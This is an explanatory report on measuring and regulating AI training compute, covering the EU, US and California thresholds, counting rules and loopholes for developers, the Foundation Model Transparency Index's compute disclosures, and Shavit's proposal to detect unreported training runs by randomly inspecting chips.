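Reinforcement learning also uses computation that is easy to overlook. A model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Meta used a simpler, related method for Llama 3. For each prompt, the latest version of the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a second model picked the best one for training. If the answers are about equally long, writing them takes roughly three to ten times as many operations as one training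 pass over the chosen answer, and none of this computation is counted in the 15.6 trillion tokens.

Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run. The highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. These figures may already be out of date for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

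### Epoch AI's database

Most public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, founded in 2021. Its database began as the dataset for Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which used the same two methods. By 2024 the database listed 796 notable models, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). That paper kept only the 276 models that had a compute estimate and were published between October 2015 and the end of 2023.

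The database has since grown to more than 3,500 models, going back to 1950. Epoch AI includes notable models, which it selects for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or having many users or citations. Some entries lack a compute estimate. The compute figure covers the main training run and any earlier model that the developer built on, and a separate field records fine-tuning.

Each entry also has a confidence label. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90 per cent confidence intervals:

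| Label | True value probably within a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilisation is uncertain |
| Likely | 10 | Another input is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | Analysts had to guess the hardware or the training time |

The label reflects the least certain of the compute, parameter and dataset size figures, so the compute estimate may be better than its label suggests. Even so, the ranges can span more than one legal threshold. A "Speculative" estimate of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP covers about 10<sup>24</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which includes both the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and the former American one of 10<sup>26</sup>. GPT-4, released in 2023, is labelled "Speculative" because its estimate rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training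 run. Researchers can use Epoch's estimates to track how compute is growing across hundreds of models, but an estimate this uncertain could not establish whether a particular company had broken a rule.

The training compute of some models from 2025 and 2026 is easy to estimate because their parameter and token counts are public. *UberWeb* lists figures for fifteen models, including Trinity Large and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B used the most training compute of the fifteen, 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a twentieth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

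The evidence on the largest commercial models can be much more indirect. Epoch's $500 million estimate for OpenAI's final runs includes GPT-4.5, released in 2025, but doesn't by itself give a FLOP figure for that model. The article in Transformer compares Grok 4's training data with that of other models, but this comparison is not enough to apply either formula.

Gaps in the public record also affect predictions of how many models a threshold will cover. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030. It warns that it will increasingly undercount such models as the largest ones further exceed the threshold, because models just above it will receive less attention and documentation.

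Epoch AI has recently begun to estimate computing capacity by company as well as by model. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates could help a verifier judge whether a company had enough chips for a training run of a given size, but not how much computation went into any one model.

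## What the law should count as training compute

A law with a compute threshold has to specify whether developers count only the main training run or also other work, such as generating synthetic data, training one model to teach another and testing for dangerous behaviour. Otherwise, a developer near the threshold may avoid the law's requirements by moving computation from an activity that counts to one that doesn't.

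### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Applies since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
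| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

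California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

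### What counts in the European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official answer to what should count as training compute. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines.

As a general rule, developers must count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning as well as the main training run. They must also count the computation used to generate synthetic data that they keep private. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the computation that produced those weights counts too.

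The European Commission leaves out several other activities:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that don't improve the model, such as safety evaluations
- experiments that help only because people learn from them
- training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach the new one
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
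- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

A developer has to estimate the total before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It may use either standard method, by operations or by hardware, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. An estimate of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore be acceptable for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

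The Commission also uses a second, much lower figure of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It will normally regard a model above that figure as "general-purpose" if the model can produce language or turn text into images or video. This brings lighter duties, such as documentation. The draft guidelines proposed 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. A model below the figure can still be general-purpose, and some models above it are not. For example, a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if training it took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For models without systemic risk, developers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights.

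The guidelines also cover modified models. When the original developer keeps working on a model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. An outside company normally becomes responsible for a modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used in the original training. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A company that becomes responsible needs to document only its changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for systemic risk.

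A third of the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. The Commission concedes that few current modifications may qualify and calls the rule forward-looking. The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup>, but the addition is too small to make the second company responsible. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide otherwise.

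### Seven principles for counting

When Casper and colleagues wrote their proposal, they knew of only two earlier sets of public guidance, the Commission's draft and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. They thought both would let developers leave out too much compute, and proposed seven principles, most of which address a particular way of cheating or a bad incentive.

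1. Count everything the developer spends on the way to the finished system. Under a narrow definition, a developer can move work outside the count. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that learned partly from the outputs of a more powerful one, DeepSeek-R1. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1.
2. Leave out resources that were already free for anyone to use. Records of how people made them are often poor, and anyone can already build on them. But a developer could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource, so regulators may want to count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months.
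3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by doing less safety work. Developers may also label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they should have to justify each exemption.
4. Accept reasonable estimates. A company that pays to use another company's private model usually can't know how much computation its queries took. Regulators can publish acceptable methods and margins of error to discourage convenient guesses.
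5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check. Without one, developers could grant themselves exemptions that nobody else ever examines.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that crossing either one is enough. Text written by people is expensive but takes no computation, while text written by a model is cheap but takes a lot, and a developer could switch between them to stay below a single limit.
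7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because new techniques can make them obsolete.

Casper and colleagues' sixth principle would cover a developer training a new model if it exceeded either limit, whereas California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it only if it exceeded both.

The first principle is the hardest to apply. A technique discovered in one project may help every later model, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will be unclear. Experiments can also take far more computation than final training runs, as Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI suggest. Counting all experiments against one model could increase its total several times over, so a regulator that did this would probably need a higher threshold to cover the same models.

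### One developer, three totals

The example of an invented company, Larch, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Larch trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and never released it. Larch used it to generate 2 trillion tokens of text and kept the best of that text. It then trained a smaller model, with 100 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens that included the text it kept. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation, and the larger model is called the teacher.

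Before releasing the small model, Larch fine-tunes it to program better, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and tests its safety. The first three figures below are calculated using 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the teacher model generates. The rest are assumptions. All figures are in units of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Activity | Compute used | Main run only | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
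|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Writing synthetic data | 1.2 | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Training the teacher | 18.0 | – | – | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning for programming | 1.3 | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Training to refuse requests | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Safety tests | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| **Total counted** | | **7.2** | **10.2** | **27.7** |

The European threshold is 10 in these units. Larch is below it if only the main run counts, just above it under the Commission's rules, and far above it under Casper and colleagues' principles. It is below the American threshold of 100 in all three cases.

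Under the Commission's rules, safety training that teaches the model to refuse requests appears to count, because it changes the model's weights. Without it, the total would be 9.7. Larch could therefore avoid the systemic-risk duties by skipping this training, an incentive the third principle is meant to remove.

Larch could also publish its synthetic data. The Commission doesn't count the computation behind publicly accessible data, so the total would fall to 9.0 even with the refusal training included. Casper and colleagues' six-month rule would prevent this.

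Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the teacher. Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft for counting teacher models, but the final version excludes them. Their own principles also have an awkward result, because Larch's total would be 9.7 instead of 27.7 if it had used an equally good teacher that another company had already released openly. The finished model might be just as capable. They would answer that anyone could have used the open teacher, so regulating Larch would not prevent others from gaining that ability.

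### Gaps that better counting would not close

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways a developer can get a more capable model without a matching increase in the compute the law counts. They wrote when Executive Order 14110 was still in force and before the Commission issued its guidelines, but most of these problems remain.

The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold, so a developer could have stopped the main run below the threshold and called any further training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from published scaling experiments, in which about 14.4 per cent more compute reduced a model's error by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest change that could be distinguished from chance. This is a reasonable way to separate routine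 adjustment from continued training, but a small change in average error may hide a large change in one dangerous skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 1 per cent or less of the original compute.

Distillation and related ways of reusing models are a bigger problem. They can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to about ten. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or using a threshold ten times lower for models made this way. Either remedy would cover Larch. But lowering the threshold tenfold for everybody would be too blunt, because ten is close to the largest reduction these techniques achieve. In one comparison Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a reduction by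 a factor of two and a half.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters, which saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to reflect the saving. The Commission's guidelines now address part of the problem by requiring developers to count the compute used to produce any weights they start from. The guidelines still do not adjust for the enlarged model's more efficient learning.

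The last gap is the extra computation that a finished model can use on each question, for example to generate many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per question can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They propose converting this extra computation into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might then count as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>.

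This would be difficult to enforce. The conversion rate varies by task, and mathematics and programming keep improving with extra computation after other abilities have levelled off. The amount of inference can also change with every question, long after the developer has notified a regulator. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that longer answers cost more, which may discourage developers from using this route for a popular service. The expense would do less to deter someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a criminal looking for a way into a computer system.

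### Is compute still a useful filter?

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as an initial filter, and they compare them to other simple legal triggers. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, for instance, must assess the risks they pose to society. Regulators can use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine, even though it doesn't show that a platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods generally gets a less capable model.

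Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued against relying on such thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her point that many changes that make models much better add nothing to the count of training operations. She prefers thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

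Like Hooker, Heim and Koessler regard compute as a crude proxy and want regulators to update thresholds. They disagree with Hooker about whether a crude measure is good enough when crossing the threshold leads mainly to tests and reports. The answer depends on which models the threshold misclassifies, because catching a harmless model creates some unnecessary work for its developer, while missing a dangerous one may mean that nobody examines it.

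More efficient algorithms make the second mistake more likely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a little over two years after a model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a developer could match it with 10<sup>25</sup>. A threshold would therefore have to keep falling to cover models with the same abilities.

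Rising budgets and cheaper chips, however, are reasons to raise the threshold, because they allow more models to cross it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and thought there might be several others. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around twenty. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so by that definition the threshold should rise as those models improve.

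After DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do with less compute, the Commission could either raise the threshold to reduce the burden on companies or lower it to recognise that capable models were becoming cheaper to train, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports from an internal note that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

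Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, pose a harder problem for Heim and Koessler's proposal. They recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning then took so little compute. They did not expect later improvements to let a model match others trained with tens or hundreds of times more compute. But reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning after the main run and on extra computation for each answer, and the proposed method would count neither.

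In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable OpenAI model. It explained that OpenAI had focused on improving a smaller model after its main training run. Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation of models to use more compute again. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the generally more capable GPT-5.

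This supports Hooker's view that compute is a poor way to rank models, but it is a weaker objection to using compute as a filter. Both models very probably took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so both would have exceeded the European threshold. It is much less clear that GPT-5 exceeded the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in California's law. A compute threshold can still work despite errors of this kind if it is well below the level of the most advanced models and includes reinforcement learning. Counting only the main run is now hard to justify.

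A low threshold covers more harmless models, so developers need a way to seek exemptions. The European Commission lets them argue that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it won't accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model. It can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact justify it. This is the most direct way to cover models that gain their abilities during inference, but officials first have to notice and assess them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

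## What developers disclose about their training compute

A law can require a developer to report its training compute to officials, but everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to publish. The most systematic record of those choices is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based mainly at Stanford University has run since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) In the December 2025 edition, only two of thirteen companies disclosed how much compute they used to train their main model.

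### How the index works

The team scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about one flagship model, giving a point for each adequate answer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which launched the project, aimed to provide data for debates about transparency and encourage companies to publish more.

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to report on all 100 indicators and gave them four to six weeks. Seven did so. One that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team used company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings to write its own reports on six companies it considered too important to omit, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

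The researchers also had an AI agent search the same sources. It often found information they had missed about how companies distribute and monitor their models, but never more than one extra item per company about data, compute and other inputs. Careless searching is therefore unlikely to explain the missing compute information.

Two members of the team score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then receives its draft scores and can correct them or disclose more. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

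### The nine questions about compute

Nine of the indicators concern compute. Wan and colleagues publish each company's total for these nine and name most of the companies behind each answer, which is enough to work out the counts below.

| Indicator | What the company must disclose | Companies meeting it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Who supplied the computing | 9 |
| Hardware | The type and number of the main chips | 4 |
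| Duration | How long the final training run took | 3 |
| Carbon | Emissions from the final run | 3 |
| Internal allocation | How the company divided compute among its teams | 3 |
| Final-run compute | Total operations in the final run | 2 |
| Compute including R&D | Total operations including experiments | 2 |
| Energy | Energy used in the final run | 2 |
| Water | Clean water used in the final run | 2 |

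IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, met all nine criteria. DeepSeek met four, and AI21 Labs and Meta met two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI met only the first, by saying that they used their own data centres. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI met none.

The two companies with full marks train fairly small models, and both reported totals well below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Across the index, Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about the models that probably used the most compute.

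Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not earn the point for final-run compute in the table, but outsiders can still roughly estimate it with the 6ND formula. The formula uses the size of the training data, which all three disclosed, and the number of parameters, which anyone can count from the released weights.

The rules also let a company round its total to one significant figure, though it must explain its method. A reported total of 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could therefore mean anything from 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a company could earn the point without making clear whether its model exceeds the European threshold.

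### What IBM and Writer reported

IBM calculated that training its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by multiplying the measured speed of its chips by 832,102 chip-hours, according to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, about 2 per cent more. IBM also told the index team that the final pre-training run cost $2 million, or about $2.40 per chip-hour, which is a plausible price for renting a data-centre chip. The compute figure is for Granite 3.0, although the team was scoring a later version, Granite 3.3.

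In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company Writer used the 6ND formula to estimate that training its Palmyra X5 model, with 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, took 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Writer put the total including experiments at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 25 times as much. IBM's equivalent total was 5.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about nine times the compute used in the final run of its 8B model, but it covers the whole Granite 3.0 family.

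Writer's answers on compute and cost are hard to reconcile. It said the model cost a total of $7 million to $8 million, but 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about $21 million at the rental rate that Heim and Koessler called rather optimistic. Writer may have left some experiments out of the cost, or one of the figures may be wrong. The scorers awarded points for both answers because a company only has to give a figure and, for compute, explain its method. A verifier would also have to ask for the job logs that Writer says it used.

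The example answers that the team sent to companies could also cause confusion. They cite the counting method in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* for both compute totals. That method excludes model versions that the developer trained and then discarded, but the second total is supposed to include a company's experimental work, much of which consists of such versions.

### Comparing the three editions

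| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who prepared the reports | Index team | Companies | 7 by companies, 6 by index team |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) presented the rise in scores as evidence that greater transparency was feasible. Companies had new reasons to disclose information that year because the index team asked them for reports instead of relying on what they had already published. Several companies disclosed their operation counts and hardware for the first time.

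The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. It adapted another 36 from old ones, often making them stricter, and added 55 new ones. The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged about 22 points, while the other nine averaged 49. Leaving out the newcomers removes roughly half of the drop from 58.

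Developers probably did become less transparent. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and the share of developers that agreed to write a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The exceptions were IBM, which rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which rose from 56 to 72.

The compute questions changed less than most, so companies' answers to them are easier to compare:

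- AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2024, along with its energy use and an estimate of its emissions that ranged from 2 to 300 tonnes. It gave none of these in 2025. It had also listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google ones, but now said only that it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 per cent of them from Nvidia.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
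- Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100s in 2024. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips.

Wan and colleagues count Meta's change as a step backwards and did not give it the point for hardware. But chip-hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating compute, because the hardware formula uses chips multiplied by time. The lack of a technical report for Llama 4 is a more serious loss, because Meta's Llama 3 report stated the training compute of a model well above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

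### Why companies withhold the figures

For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects its competitive position. Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's counting method but won't publish the results for its own models, and its reasons are more specific. It argues that rivals could combine the number of operations with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out how Google builds its models, and that attackers might use the same information for reverse engineering.

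Google is right that the figures reveal more in combination. Anyone who knows a model's training compute and number of training tokens can estimate its active parameters by dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens. But Google didn't disclose the size of Gemini 2.5 or of its training data, so the compute total would reveal only the product of the two. Rivals might still learn something about Google's budget. The security argument is harder to assess, because Google didn't describe an attack that the figure would make easier.

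Wan and colleagues accept that companies may treat compute as a competitive advantage, given how much they invest in it. But they argue that secrecy is still largely a choice, since IBM answered every question about data, compute and other inputs. This only partly answers the concern about competition, because IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which may want assurances about a model before building on it, and neither company appears to be competing to train the largest model.

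Google also said that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. Meta's disclosure lends this some support. Meta put Llama 4's training emissions at 1,999 tonnes based on where it used the electricity, and at zero after counting its clean energy purchases.

### Weaknesses of the scoring

Developers can earn some points without disclosing the information itself. A developer that rents its chips may not know how much energy they used, and it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the company that does know. Similarly, Writer earned a point about the treatment of data workers by stating that it was unaware of its suppliers' practices. Wan and colleagues adopted this rule partly after talking to companies, and they see it as a way to identify where information is missing. A regulator could use these disclosures to find out whom to ask, but a company with an energy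 point has not necessarily published an energy figure.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports Wan and colleagues wrote. The team attributes this mainly to facts that only a company could supply. They also compared the two groups on six indicators for which any evidence would already be public, such as whether the company had released its model weights. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others averaged 3.5, which suggests that the others are also somewhat more secretive.

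The treatment of open models is more debatable. Alibaba scored 26 and OpenAI 35, even though anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen 3 and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the weights of its o3. Wan and colleagues respond that releasing weights differs from releasing information, and that the five developers of open models outscored the other eight on average. For compute they are mostly right, because the weights show how many parameters a model has but not how long it trained or on how much data. Still, outsiders can examine the weights themselves, while most of the other points depend on trusting what a company says.

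The institute that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the project's history. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores. Readers can check individual decisions in the published company reports.

### Other public records

No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early October. Epoch AI's database covers many more models, but it includes Epoch's own estimates as well as developers' figures. In one count, Epoch identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That number can rise even if developers disclose less. Epoch's *Large-Scale AI Models* explains that many developers, including those of Claude 3 and the video generator Sora, gave too little detail for an estimate. Epoch listed large models of this kind as "unconfirmed"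 to avoid leaving them out.

Financial disclosures are another source. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the computing costs reported by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had not replied to the index team. Accounts show what a company spent on computing over a period, so Epoch had to estimate how much went on each model's final run.

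### What regulators receive

The European Union's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and to give this information to regulators on request. Developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold must also notify the European Commission, but they do not have to publish their training compute.

Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Under the code, companies are only "encouraged to consider" whether they can make the documentation public. Of the companies in the index, seven had signed the whole code when Wan and colleagues wrote their paper, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the companies that had not signed. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the index, helped write the code.

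The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which Wan and colleagues expect to raise scores for data in later editions of the index. The Act has no similar requirement for compute, so a company like Google could give the Commission its exact training compute and still earn no point for it.

The United States briefly had a confidential system of its own under Executive Order 14110. California's SB 53 relies more on publication, but it requires developers to publish safety information, not their training compute. Reports of serious incidents go to the state's emergency services office. A company that publishes a safety framework because the law requires it reveals that it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but not how far the total exceeds that threshold.

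## Catching large training runs by inspecting a sample of chips

A developer can report one model's training compute accurately and not report another's. In 2023 Shavit proposed finding unreported training runs by inspecting a random sample of an operator's AI chips. A small sample can be enough because a large run uses many chips, and nearly all of them would hold a record of the model they helped to train.

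### The three parts of the design

Firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments and copies the part of the model held in memory to the operator's own storage. Shavit calls this copy a weight snapshot. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot and either stores the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The verifier can later use the hash to confirm that the operator has handed over the right copy. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when a snapshot was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

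In the data centre, the operator keeps a training transcript of every run, containing the data, settings and intermediate weights someone could use to recheck the run. The operator regularly reports the hashes its chips have logged, together with a hashed transcript that accounts for each one. It has to do this even for small runs, because a snapshot contains only part of a model and doesn't show how large the run was.

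Governments track each chip from the factory to its owner and record its serial number in a shared register. The verifier picks serial numbers at random, and the operator must present those chips at its data centre or send them to a neutral site. An inspector checks each serial number, compares the logged hashes with the operator's reports and looks for signs of tampering.

### Why one chip is enough

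If an inspector finds a hash from a forbidden run, the operator has to explain it with a transcript. The true transcript would reveal the whole run's data and compute, because every chip involved was training part of the same model. A false transcript should fail the verifier's checks, though Shavit left open how to make those checks reliable. An operator with no transcript has already broken the rules. Destroying the log or selling the chip doesn't help, since a damaged or missing chip would also prompt an investigation.

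An operator who has used 300 chips for a forbidden run therefore needs the inspectors to miss every one that logged a snapshot.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

**s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e<sup>−f·Tm</sup>))] × Tm / T**

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718. The other symbols are:

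| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | The result |
| p | Required probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Training compute above which the rule applies, in FLOP | Varies |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup>, for an H100 |
| C | Number of chips the operator owns | Varies |
| T | Length of the training run, in days | 365 |
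| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by an operator with 100,000 chips.

1. The run would take a single H100 about 114,600 days, so finishing it in 365 days takes at least 314 chips. That is 0.314 per cent of the operator's chips.
2. A chip that logs a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one in 30 days.
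3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.298 per cent chance of holding a snapshot from the run.
4. The chance that every inspection misses shrinks with each extra chip. It falls to 10 per cent after about 771 inspections.

The last part of the formula, Tm/T, spreads these inspections over the year, at about 63 every 30 days. The caption to Shavit's table gives T as 30 days, but his published figures match T = 365 and Tm = 30. Setting both to 30 days would give 758 inspections a year, so the discrepancy matters little here.

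The table shows how many inspections a year the formula requires for other runs. The first four rows come from Shavit, and the last applies his settings to a run five times the size of California's threshold. A dash means the operator has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

| Size of run, H (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
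| 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – | 14 | 1,530 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more of the operator's chips or use them for longer. With Shavit's settings, the verifier needs roughly 2.4 inspections a year for every run of size H that the operator's chips could complete in that year. The 100,000 chips in the example could complete about 320 runs of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but only six of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

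An operator can do little to avoid detection by changing the length of the training run. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to find one of those chips, but inspectors have more chances before the run ends. Shavit calculates that the probability of detection falls by less than 5 per cent even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

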